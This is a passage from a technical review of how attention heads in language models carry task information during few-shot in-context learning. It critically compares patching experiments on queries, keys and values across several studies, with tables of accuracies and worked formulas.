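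$$\hat y_{n+1} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{n+1})$$

With $\eta = 1$ and two demonstrations, (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 1, the head computes 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 for the test input (3, 1). This is correct, since $w$ is (2, 1). In this prompt, (2, 1) exists only as the sum of the keys weighted by their values, and is not itself a key, a query or a value.

The formula for the score gives the view some further support. If we multiply all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix $M$ and all its keys by the inverse of $M$'s transpose, then, leaving aside rotation and normalization, every score stays the same:

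$$(Mq)\cdot(M^{-\top}k) = q \cdot k$$

So the meaning of a direction among a head's keys depends on how the queries use it. The keys still carry information, though. Because $M$ is invertible, we can decode from the new keys anything we could decode from the old ones. The view is about what keys do, and it is compatible with keys that contain the class of a sentence.

### The two-tower hypothesis

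Yu and Ananiadou (2024) proposed an early version of this view in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J four labelled sentences and a fifth to classify, using five datasets that included film reviews and news topics. The labels were "foo" and "bar", so the models could not rely on what the labels mean.

They looked for heads that did well on two measures: how much accuracy fell when they set the head's parameters to zero, and how much the head's output directly raised the log-probability of the predicted label. Twelve heads in each model stood out, six that support "foo" and six that support "bar". Yu and Ananiadou report that intervening on these heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Those figures match the averages over runs in which they zeroed only the six heads for the correct label, not all twelve:

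| Model | Correct label | All heads intact | "foo" heads zeroed | "bar" heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

Without its "foo" heads, Llama answers "bar" almost every time, whichever label is right, so its accuracy over both kinds of prompt is about 50%. Zeroing heads that always promoted "foo" and ignored the demonstrations would have the same effect. The zeroing therefore shows which heads the model needs to give each label, but not that these heads match anything.

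The evidence for matching comes from attention. Yu and Ananiadou compared prompts of the form "S0: bar S1: bar S2: foo S3: foo S4:" with the same prompts after swapping the two labels. The test input, S4, has the same class as S2 and S3, so the swap changes the correct answer from "foo" to "bar". In Llama, the attention of the "foo" heads to "foo" tokens fell by 21.8%, and the attention of the "bar" heads to "bar" tokens rose by 91.4%. GPT-J showed the same pattern. The vectors that the heads copy from these tokens did not change in a consistent direction. In Llama's "foo" heads, for example, the vectors copied from "foo" tokens favoured "foo" 26.5% more strongly, although the model had moved towards "bar". Yu and Ananiadou concluded that the answer changes mainly because of the change in attention.

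From this they built their hypothesis:

1. In the early layers, each label token collects features of the sentence before it, and the final position collects features of the test input and, to a lesser extent, of the demonstrations.
2. In the important heads of later layers, the key matrix and the query matrix map these two sets of features into a shared space, where the dot product measures how similar they are.
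3. The value and output matrices extract the label, and the head copies more of it the greater the similarity.

They call the query and key matrices "two towers". The term comes from search and recommendation systems that use one network to encode a request and another to encode a candidate, then compare the two with a dot product.

In a case study in GPT-2 large, the prompt labelled "love" and "like" as "bar", labelled "eight" and "two" as "foo", and then gave "one". Yu and Ananiadou looked up the vocabulary words closest to the key and value vectors of one important head. The key at the label after "love" was near "goddess" and "happiness", and the key at the label after "two" was near "infinity", "three" and "twelve". The values at the same tokens were near "BAR" and "foo". So the keys seem to represent the demonstrated word and the values its label.

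The hypothesis also explains why models tend to predict the label that occurs more often in the prompt, since more tokens add to its share of the attention. When Yu and Ananiadou removed one "foo" demonstration, total attention to "foo" tokens fell and attention to "bar" tokens rose. Giving more weight to the outputs from the rarer label's tokens reduced the resulting changes in accuracy by 29.1% in Llama and 14.9% in GPT-J.

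But the attention shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yu and Ananiadou grouped attention by label and the labels had moved. "Foo" follows S2 and S3 in the first prompt but S0 and S1 in the second. A head that attended to the label after S3 in both prompts would appear to shift from "foo" to "bar" without changing its attention at all. Applying their percentage changes to their average attention scores gives approximate figures for each pair of sentences:

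| Heads | Labels after S0 and S1, first prompt → second | Labels after S2 and S3, first prompt → second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, "foo" heads | 0.05 → 0.58 | 0.74 → 0.11 |
| Llama, "bar" heads | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| GPT-J, "foo" heads | 0.04 → 0.31 | 0.54 → 0.12 |
| GPT-J, "bar" heads | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.22 → 0.38 |

Llama's "bar" heads attend to the same demonstrations in both prompts, so only the label they copy can have changed. The "foo" heads change their attention, but mostly because the word "foo" has moved, and they attend to it even when it is the wrong answer. They attend to it somewhat more when it is right (0.74 versus 0.58). This difference could come from the match between the test input and the demonstrations, or from position, because the matching demonstrations come last in both prompts.

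Yu and Ananiadou also never patched queries and keys separately. Moving the labels changes both the keys at the label tokens and the query at the final position, which attended to those labels in earlier layers. They attribute the shift in attention to the final position's features, but reading attention weights and zeroing whole heads can't show whether the shift came from the query or the keys.

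### Exchanging the labels

Gao and Gao used nearly the same swap two years later and patched keys and values separately. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt leaves every sentence in place but reverses the mapping that the demonstrations teach, so it is closer to a change of task than replacing a single sentence is. In Qwen3-4B, the swap lowers the margin by 7.18 nats. The informative patches copy only some of the label tokens' keys or values.

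Copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 produced 86% of the effect on prompts with twelve demonstrations. Qwen3-4B has 8 key-value groups per layer, so this patch covers 72 groups. Patching three of them, in layers 22, 24 and 29, produced about half of the effect, and patching the one in layer 24 by itself produced a quarter. Patching random sets of the same size moved the margin by 0.03 nats or less.

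In the eight sharpest reader heads, the values from the exchanged prompt moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while the keys moved it by +0.56, towards the original answer. The sentence swap instead had its effect through these heads' keys. So to a first approximation, a reader head's keys identify which demonstrations resemble the test sentence, and its values supply the answer.

The approximation isn't perfect. The sentences are the same in both prompts, so only the labels can make the keys differ, and an effect of +0.56 nats means that the keys contain some trace of the labels. Gao and Gao do not explain why this effect works against the exchange. Their separate figures for the values all come from Qwen3-4B. For the same layers in SmolLM3, they report the effect of patching keys and values together.

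This result seems to contradict Yu and Ananiadou, who attributed the changed answer to attention. Grouping their attention scores by sentence removes much of the conflict. Llama's "bar" heads behave like Qwen's readers, which keep attending to the same demonstrations and copy a different label from them. The "foo" heads instead attend mostly to one particular label, so they can change the answer only by attending to it more or less.

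The label exchange is stronger evidence for the role of the values than the patches of Bakalova and colleagues, because it changes the mapping, whereas their source and target prompts demonstrated the same task. But the exchange changes only the names of the classes, so it can't show where the model holds the choice between sorting by sentiment and sorting by topic.

### How much attention a match attracts

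If the match determines which demonstrations count, then the attention a head pays to matching demonstrations should follow from a few numbers. Suppose a prompt has $N$ label tokens, of which $n$ match the class of the test input. Let $L$ be the score of a matching label, counted from the score of the others, and let $c$ stand for the combined weight of the attention sink and all other tokens before normalization. The softmax then gives the matching labels a share of

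$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + c}$$

With $L = 2$, $c = 20$ and twelve demonstrations, the six matching labels together get 63% of the attention when there are two classes. With six classes, only two labels match, and together they get 33%.

The equation only groups the terms of the softmax, so some choice of $L$ and $c$ will fit any single prompt. Gao and Gao tested whether one choice for each head also works across prompts. They varied the number of classes among twelve demonstrations from two to six, and the equation came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. The same constants also predicted the share for prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

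They failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13 and over 90% of the predictions were too high. A head's attention to the sink was nearly constant, as was its total attention to matching labels. One reader in layer 29, for example, gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. So in longer prompts the match still determines how a head divides its attention between classes, but adding matching demonstrations mostly spreads the same attention over more labels.

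Gao and Gao also checked that matching and copying are enough to do the task. They set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand, without training it. Its keys at the label tokens contain the class of each sentence, its query at the final position contains the class of the test sentence, and its values contain the labels. On prompts with repeated labels, the model gives the right answer an advantage of 0.83 nats. Removing the heads that supply the classes reduces this advantage to zero. This shows that the mechanism works, but a trained model might use another one.

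### Switching context on for the match and for the values

For tasks such as the past tense, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much the match and the values each contribute. They started from the observation that function vectors usually get better when the demonstrations can attend to one another. This could be because the final position then attends to better demonstrations, or because the demonstrations have better values.

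They took queries and keys either from the uncontextualized run or from the ordinary one, and chose the values separately in the same way. Write $F(a, b)$ for the best injection accuracy of the resulting function vector, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the ordinary run and 0 if not, and $b$ is the same for the values. The whole gain from context is

$$G = F(1,1) - F(0,0)$$

To divide it, Wang and colleagues used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. With two participants there are two orders:

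$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big]$$

They applied this to six models, five ambiguous tasks, three prompt lengths and two arrangements of the demonstrations, which makes 180 configurations. They counted a side as active if it contributed at least 0.05, or 5 percentage points of accuracy:

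| Model | Only queries and keys active | Only values active | Both active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 |

Queries and keys were active in 146 configurations and values in 56. The count for values varied by model, from 22 of 30 configurations in Gemma 2 9B to 1 of 30 in Llama 3.1 8B. On unambiguous tasks, context often made little difference, and neither the queries and keys nor the values were active in 48 of 90 configurations. Of the other 42, queries and keys were active in 37 and values in 17.

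So context helps mainly by improving the match. But the design switches queries and keys together, which means $\phi_{QK}$ could come from better keys, a better query or both. Wang and colleagues could have used the same rule to divide it between the two, but they did not.

The experiment also divides only the accuracy gained from context between the two contributions. Suppose a function vector reaches 60% accuracy without context and 80% with it. The two contributions then add up to the 20-point gain. The first 60 points also depend on values, because an attention head can output nothing else, but they don't count towards $\phi_V$. A value computed without context still contains the word "made". The small contribution of the values here is therefore consistent with their large contribution in the label exchange, where the answer could change only if the values did.

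There is also a difficulty with the Shapley value that matters especially for this view. Consider three made-up cases:

| Case | $F(0,0)$ | $F(1,0)$ | $F(0,1)$ | $F(1,1)$ | $\phi_{QK}$ | $\phi_V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side helps separately | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both sides are necessary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Either side is enough | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

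The last two cases have the same Shapley values although they describe opposite mechanisms. A strong form of the view, on which a better match is useless without better values, predicts the second case. Only the four accuracies can distinguish that case from the third. Wang and colleagues plot these accuracies in an appendix but don't use them to count active sides. The formulas make the two contributions add up to $G$ in every case, although Wang and colleagues write that this happens when the effects are additive. The sum therefore doesn't show whether the two sides interact.

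Finally, the threshold counts only improvements. Wang and colleagues report that contextualized values sometimes lower accuracy, but these cases are counted the same as those where the values make no difference. To see how context changes the values, they kept the queries and keys contextualized and compared the average function vectors with and without context in the values. The cosine similarity was between about 0.75 and 0.98. In ambiguous tasks, contextualized values generally moved the function vector towards the one that all-unambiguous prompts produce. One would expect this to raise accuracy, and Wang and colleagues leave open why it sometimes doesn't.

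### Function vectors as weighted sums

If the match sets the weights and the values supply the content, the function vector of a prompt should be close to a weighted sum with one term for each demonstration. Wang and colleagues tested this with the same fit that gave the weights for the past-tense prompts. Here $v_i$ is the function vector that forms when the final position can attend only to demonstration $i$ and the test input:

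$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Part of this view is true by definition. If a head attends only to demonstrations and its query, keys and values are fixed, its output on the full prompt is exactly $\sum_i a_i o_i$, where $o_i$ is its output when it can attend only to demonstration $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of attention that demonstration $i$ gets in the full prompt. This holds because hiding the other demonstrations doesn't change the ratios of attention within demonstration $i$.

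The real test is harder because hiding demonstrations changes what the final position reads in early layers, which changes its queries in later layers. It is also harder because $a_i$ differs between heads and prompts, while Wang and colleagues fitted a single weight for each place in the prompt, shared by all FV heads and a whole batch of prompts. The fit was still close. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the true function vector was at least 0.925, and the average $R^2$, the share of variation that the sum explains, was at least 0.875.

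They ran two null tests to measure how much of this could arise without any real correspondence. In one, they took the single-demonstration vectors from other prompts in the batch. In the other, they shuffled the vectors' dimensions and randomly reversed some signs. The shuffling and sign changes preserve the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but point them in unrelated directions.

| Single-demonstration vectors | Cosine similarity | $R^2$ |
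|---|---|---|
| From the same prompt (Gemma 2 2B) | at least 0.925 | at least 0.875 |
| From other prompts in the batch | often 0.80–0.85 | often 0.70–0.80 |
| Dimensions shuffled, signs reversed | near 0 | near 0, often negative |

The second test rules out that any set of vectors with this geometry would do. The first shows that most of the fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. Write each single-demonstration vector as a shared part plus its own part, $v_i = u + e_i$. The weighted sum is then

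$$\sum_i w_i v_i = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big) u + \sum_i w_i e_i$$

Any weights with the right total reproduce the shared part equally well, so only the smaller second term depends on how the weights are divided among the demonstrations. The additive account of the function vector is therefore well supported, but the high cosine similarity is weaker evidence about each demonstration's weight.

When Wang and colleagues inject the weighted sums into zero-shot prompts, the sums recover most of the accuracy of the true function vectors. In a smaller check with twenty demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models, the cosine similarities were 0.85 to 0.97, and the sums reached 82% to 112% of the true vectors' accuracy.

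The fit is also evidence about what kind of match these heads compute. In the theoretical head at the start of this section, the weight on a demonstration is $x_i \cdot x_{n+1}$, which changes with every test input and can even be negative. If FV heads worked like this, fixed weights shared by many prompts should do badly. Wang and colleagues conclude that FV heads weight a demonstration by how clearly it identifies the task, not by how much its input resembles the test input. Gao and Gao's reader heads instead give more weight to demonstrations whose class matches the test sentence. Both kinds of head match queries with keys and copy values, but they match different things, so results from one kind don't necessarily carry over to the other.

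### The few dimensions in which queries and keys match

Patching a whole key replaces everything in it. To study a match more precisely, one would want to know which of the key's dimensions produce it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a method for this:

1. Choose a property that the head might match, such as the category of an item.
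2. Collect pairs of a query and a key that agree on the property, and pairs that disagree, keeping other properties balanced between the two sets.
3. For each pair, multiply every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key, which gives a matrix. Average these matrices within each set and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{agree}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{disagree}\big]$$

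4. Apply a singular value decomposition, which breaks $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. The number of pairs that account for 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$ is the number of dimensions in which the property is matched.

For example, let the query be $(c, m)$ and the key $(z, r)$, where $c$ and $z$ are +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $m$ and $r$ contain unrelated information. The product $cz$ is 1 when the classes agree and −1 when they don't, so the difference is 2. The other three products have the same average in both sets and cancel:

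$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The method has found one direction in the queries and one in the keys. It uses only products of the two, so it fits the view that neither means much on its own.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small attention heads they had trained to match two known properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both properties. When the head lacked room, it represented them in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them.

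They then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct. In filter heads, each category took up a single dimension. They also studied prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and then ask, for instance, which box the jam is in. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the order or by the object's identity. Matching by order usually took two or three dimensions, and matching by identity nine or ten.

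To test whether these dimensions matter, Lee and colleagues exchanged only this part of the keys of two tokens, $a$ and $b$. With $P$ as the projection onto the matching dimensions, the new keys are

$$k_a' = k_a + P(k_b - k_a), \qquad k_b' = k_b + P(k_a - k_b)$$

In filter heads, exchanging a five-dimensional part, with one dimension per category, moved much of the attention from an item of the requested category to another item. Exchanging five random dimensions moved far less. Some attention stayed on the original item even after the category part was exchanged, so the heads must also match on something else. In the box prompts, exchanging either the order part or the identity part moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it.

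Sen Sharma and colleagues had shown that swapping two whole keys changes which item the model picks. Lee and colleagues later narrowed this down to a few dimensions, but their result is weaker in one respect, because they measured only attention, not the model's answer.

The same dimensions can also explain an individual score. A query splits into the part that matches by order, the part that matches by identity and a remainder, and the score splits accordingly:

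$$\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d} = \frac{q_{\text{order}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d} + \frac{q_{\text{identity}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d} + \frac{q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}$$

The last term shows how much of the score the two known properties don't explain. If the two parts overlap, the result depends on which is removed first. In one example, a head gave one wrong box a high score for its order and another a high score for its identity. The final attention weights would largely have hidden this.

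Experimenters have to name the property in advance to use this method, and Lee and colleagues haven't applied it to few-shot prompts. But it could show whether keys still encode sentiment when the demonstrations sort by topic, which patching whole keys doesn't settle. An experimenter could find the sentiment dimension in prompts that sort by sentiment, and check whether the keys in topic prompts still separate complaints from compliments along it. Exchanging only that dimension and measuring the margin would show whether the answer depends on sentiment information in the keys.

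## How prompt order and the meaning of task information change the answer

The three views look like rival answers to one question, but researchers use "task information" for at least four different things:

| Information | Example | Where patches have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Which mapping applies | Complaints get "bar", or verbs go to the past tense | Values at the label tokens, or the residual stream at the final position |
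| Which demonstrations reveal the mapping | "make → made" rules out copying, and "let → let" doesn't | Keys at the demonstrations, matched by a query that has read related words |
| Which class an example belongs to | This sentence is a complaint | Keys at the label tokens for demonstrations, the final position's query for the test input |
| Whether to read the demonstrations at all | No label repeats, so the heads attend to the sink | The final position's query |

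Gao and Gao's label exchange changed the mapping, while their sentence swap changed a class, so it is no contradiction that the first acted on the sharpest reader heads through their values and the second through their keys. (The sentence swap isn't quite pure, because a demonstration that labels a complaint "foo" is also evidence against the mapping.)

The same distinction explains why two papers seem to disagree about the test input. Wang and colleagues cite Yu and Ananiadou as finding that the test input shapes attention to the demonstrations, and Bakalova and colleagues as finding that it is not the main influence. Yu and Ananiadou studied classification, where a head needs information about the test sentence's class to prefer one label over another. Bakalova and colleagues studied mappings such as country to capital, where "France → Paris" is equally useful whether the test input is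 Spain or Japan.

The key view and the query view still differ partly in how they explain why heads attend more to "make → made" than to "let → let". Queries from unrelated prompts weaken that difference in attention more than we would expect if queries were fully generic. None of the experiments described so far has transferred a mapping from one few-shot prompt to another by patching only keys or only queries.

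### What a token could have seen

A key can reflect only the text up to its own token, so the place where a model holds the task may depend on where the prompt states it. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured the effect of order on reading comprehension by giving 21 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters a passage, a question and four options. Moving the passage from first to last, without changing the words, lowered average accuracy from 69.3% to 54.5%. The gap almost vanished in encoder-only models such as BERT, where every token can attend to every other.

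Ok and Lee then intervened on the option tokens in both orders:

- In passage-first prompts, they stopped the options from attending to the passage. Accuracy fell by 26.8 percentage points, to 42.5%.
- In passage-last prompts, they replaced the residual stream at the options, in the middle and late layers, with the one from passage-first prompts. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, to 60.5%, which closes about 40% of the gap.

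The first figure probably overstates the role of the options. In both the blocked prompts and the passage-last prompts, the options can't attend to the passage but the final position can, yet the models did 12 points worse on the blocked prompts. Blocking attention that a model is using seems to do some damage in itself. The second intervention is better evidence that the options' representations matter, though it doesn't separate the effect of keys from that of values.

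The forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out that a model can mark a multiple-choice option as correct when the question comes before it, but generally can't when the question comes after. Some Llama models still score at least 90% in both orders, so they must have a way to answer without such a mark.

### Asking the question before the list

Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence of both methods in a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model was equally accurate (99.3%) whether the question came before or after the list, but putting the question first reduced the success rate of patching the filter heads' queries from 86% to nearly zero.

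They had selected the filter heads on prompts with the question last, so other heads might have filled the same role when the question came first. A second experiment makes this less likely. They patched the whole residual stream at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, which changes the query input of every later head at those tokens. With the question last, patching the middle layers made the model choose the item that fits the source's criterion in about 70% of cases. With the question first, the same patches raised that item's score, but not above that of the target's own answer.

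Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that if the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it. It stores the result in the item's residual stream as a *match flag*, and the final position then looks for the flag instead of a fruit. They compare this to eager evaluation in programming, where a program computes a result in advance, rather than lazy evaluation, where it waits until it needs the result.

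To test this, they removed the flags by replacing the residual stream at each item, in every layer, with that of the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46.1% with the question first but stayed at 96.1% with the question last. Guessing from a list of five would give 20%, so even with the question first the model could find many answers without flags.

### Planting a flag on the wrong item

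Removing information can break a model for many reasons. Planting a flag is a stricter test because it predicts one particular wrong answer. Using the list from Sen Sharma and colleagues' own illustration, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take two question-first prompts with the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". The target prompt asks for the vehicle and the source prompt for the fruit.
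2. Run another prompt that asks for the animal, and save the residual stream at "Monkey" in every layer. If flags exist, this copy of "Monkey" has one.
3. For each of the other items, run a prompt with a criterion that the item doesn't meet, such as furniture for "Watch", and save its residual stream. These copies have no flag.
4. Run the target prompt with the saved copies in place of its own items. The question still asks for the vehicle, but only "Monkey" has a flag.
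5. In the same run, copy the residual stream at the last two tokens from the source prompt at a single layer. Repeat for every layer.

When step 5 affected an early layer, the model consistently chose "Monkey". The last two tokens have collected little from the prompt by then, so the planted flag decides the answer. When step 5 affected a late layer, it carried over the source's finished answer, "Peach". When the question came last, planting a flag made almost no difference at any layer.

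The prompt still contained the word "vehicle", and the copy of "Truck" still came from the word "Truck", so the final position could have found the right item without a flag. It followed the flag instead, which is close to the key view, in which earlier tokens carry a mark and the query needs little information about the task. The same model relies on a specific query when the question comes last.

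Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream, which produces both keys and values, so their experiment doesn't show that the flag acts through the keys. A key is the natural place for a flag, since a head has to attend to one item rather than the others, but showing this would require patching the items' keys alone.

When the question comes first, the final position's query still retains some information about the criterion. Sen Sharma and colleagues saved queries from question-first prompts and patched them into question-last prompts, and the model followed the source prompt's criterion in 39.8% of cases. So a query can contain a criterion that the model hardly uses in the prompt where the query formed. Finding the criterion by patching the query into another kind of prompt therefore doesn't show that the original run depended on it.

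For Gemma 2 27B, they report the success rate for all four combinations of source and target:

| Source prompt | Target with question last | Target with question first |
|---|---|---|
| Question last | 82.4% | 41.2% |
| Question first | 19.0% | 5.5% |

Putting the question first in only the target prompt halves the success rate, and putting it first in only the source prompt cuts the rate by more than three quarters. The near-zero result when both prompts put the question first therefore seems to have two causes in this model: the flags in the target compete with the patched query, and the query from the source contains a weaker form of the criterion, or one that the heads can't use as well.

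### An instruction before the demonstrations

Few-shot prompts often begin with an instruction such as "Give the past tense". Every demonstration can then reflect the stated rule, including the first, which would otherwise reflect only itself, so the model could mark demonstrations as it reads them. The list experiments suggest that patching the demonstrations' keys should therefore affect the answer more, and patching the final position's query less, than in the same prompt without the instruction. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

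One could test this with demonstrations that fit two rules. Suppose every "foo" example praises a film, every "bar" example complains about a restaurant, and the test input complains about a film. Sorting by sentiment gives "bar", and sorting by topic gives "foo". An instruction states which rule to use. If it comes after the demonstrations, their keys are identical under both rules, so exchanging them can't change the answer, and the choice between rules has to happen at the final position. If it comes before them, the keys can differ, and exchanging them might switch the answer.

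Even then, the model couldn't mark which demonstrations match the test input, because the test input still comes last. So the prediction is about the choice of rule, and the query would still have to supply the class of the test sentence.

An instruction may also change which heads the model uses to infer the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, located the most useful heads separately for prompts with instructions and prompts with demonstrations. Heads located with instructions helped more on demonstration prompts than heads located with demonstrations helped on instruction prompts. They conclude that when the model infers a task from an instruction, it uses heads that play only a minor part when it infers the task from demonstrations. If an experimenter patched the same heads in both kinds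 of prompt and found a smaller effect after an instruction, the cause could be that the model used different heads, rather than a shift from queries to keys.

### Patching one position or all of them

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) argue that no single position holds the task. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and eight tasks, such as writing a word in upper case, repeating it or counting its letters. Each prompt had five demonstrations. They averaged the residual stream at one position across ten prompts for a source task, put the average into a prompt for a different task, and counted how often the model then performed the source task.

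Replacing a single position never succeeded, in any of the 28 layers. Replacing all the demonstrations' tokens after layer 8 often did, at least when the source task was upper case and the target task was repeating the word:

| Tokens replaced after layer 8 | Answers that follow the source task |
|---|---|
| All demonstration tokens | 96% |
| Output tokens only | 94% |
| Input tokens only | 0% |

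The effect was 15% at layer 4, 30% at layer 12, and 10% at layer 16. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the demonstrations' outputs jointly carry the task in the early-middle layers, and that the final tokens have collected it by layer 16.

The patch can't distinguish between the three views, although this result looks like support for the key view. Replacing the residual stream at an output token after layer 8 changes both the keys and the values at that token in all later layers. The final position then receives different information, so its later queries change too. Under all three views, replacing everything at the outputs early enough should change the task.

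The 96% also comes from a single pair of tasks, with 50 test prompts. Over all 56 ordered pairs, Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7%. Their full table averages only 12.3%, even though it covers replacing all demonstration tokens, which they describe as slightly more effective than replacing outputs alone. The rate is zero in 43 of the 56 pairs and reaches 50% in only seven. Each entry rests on ten test prompts, so a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

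At least one high entry has a simpler explanation. With upper case as the source task and doubling a number as the target, the success rate was 100%. But the test inputs there are numbers, which upper case leaves unchanged, so a model that merely copied "5" would count as having performed the source task.

Cheng and Zhang propose that the outputs carry a template for the answer's format rather than an abstract rule, which would be another kind of task information. Transfer from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" as sentiment labels worked in 100% of cases, while transfer from upper case to upper case with a full stop never worked. But positions are hard to align when outputs differ in length, so a failed transfer between formats may reflect a misplaced patch. Even in the pair that reached 96%, upper-case outputs averaged 1.8 tokens and repeated words 2.0, so the positions can't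 always have matched.

### Why one position may not be enough

Cheng and Zhang also replaced random subsets of the roughly 19 output tokens, averaging over three pairs of tasks:

| Output tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the source task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

The paper takes the sharp threshold as a sign that every output position contributes necessary information. Its own noise test suggests otherwise, because adding strong noise to the last demonstration token did no harm in any layer.

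A simple majority rule would explain both results. If each output token adds one unit to the score of the task it demonstrates, the original task still leads by 12 to 7 when seven of the 19 tokens are replaced. The new task leads by 10 to 9 when ten are replaced, and by 19 to 0 when all are. The answer would then change only near the halfway point, even though every token contributes equally and none is necessary. Measuring the margin between the two tasks, instead of counting changed answers, would show whether the effect builds up gradually.

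On this account, replacing the last demonstration token does nothing because the other demonstrations still show the original task. The final position is different because it collects information from all of them, but Cheng and Zhang did not patch it. They tested the last demonstration token and the first token of the test input layer by layer, and also tried a separator at layer 14.

They call the first token of the test input the "query position" and conclude that it is necessary for the task, because noise there in layers 0–14 disrupted 53–100% of answers. But that token is also part of the word the model has to transform. If noise hides "cat", the model can't write "CAT", even if it has identified the task. Accuracy was still 93% when they replaced this token's value at layer 14 with the source tasks' average, which also counts against their conclusion.

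Hendel and colleagues did patch the final position, and their results show that one position can be enough. Their vectors could override demonstrations of another task, in a test close to Cheng and Zhang's:

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the patched task |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 78% |
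| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% |

The two studies differ in their models and tasks, but the position is the most obvious reason for the different results. Cheng and Zhang suggest another reason, that function vectors work because averaging over prompts captures the distributed information. But their own single-position patches also used averages, so averaging can't explain the contrast between those patches and function vectors.

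The results are consistent with each other if the task information moves from the demonstrations to the final position through the layers. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that the vector at the last token is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Replacing all the outputs in an early-middle layer and replacing the final position in a somewhat later one would then change the same information at two stages. Hendel and colleagues' patch doesn't settle whether keys or queries hold the task either. The new residual stream at the final position changes every later query there, but it also carries whatever content the heads have already copied from the demonstrations.

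### Rules that one demonstration cannot show

Whether the final position holds the whole task also depends on the task. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of patch in LLaMA-7B on two tasks. The first was to name a country's capital, which a single demonstration makes fairly clear. The second was to answer 1 for strings of six or more letters and 0 for shorter ones. A single demonstration such as "wkc → 0" doesn't determine that rule, and the model needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80% accuracy.

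On the capitals task, copying the residual stream at the final position into a prompt without useful demonstrations worked as well as real demonstrations, provided the source prompt had at least three. On the string-length task, the same patch left accuracy near chance. Zheng and colleagues then copied the residual stream at the demonstrations' answers into a prompt with different strings and random answers. In the middle layers, this brought string-length accuracy close to normal. It also helped with capitals, but in earlier layers than the final-position patch did, as one would expect if the information moves from the answers to the final position.

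Their comparison across several rules shows a smaller difference between the two patches. Chance is 50% throughout, and the middle column uses a vector averaged over many prompts:

| Rule for answering 1 | Ordinary demonstrations | Final position patched | Answer positions patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five letters, only a and b | 78% | 61% | 66% |
| More than five letters, any letters | 72% | 56% | 63% |
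| Digit of 5 or more | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number at least the first, 8 demonstrations | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Second number at least the first, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 56% | 61% |

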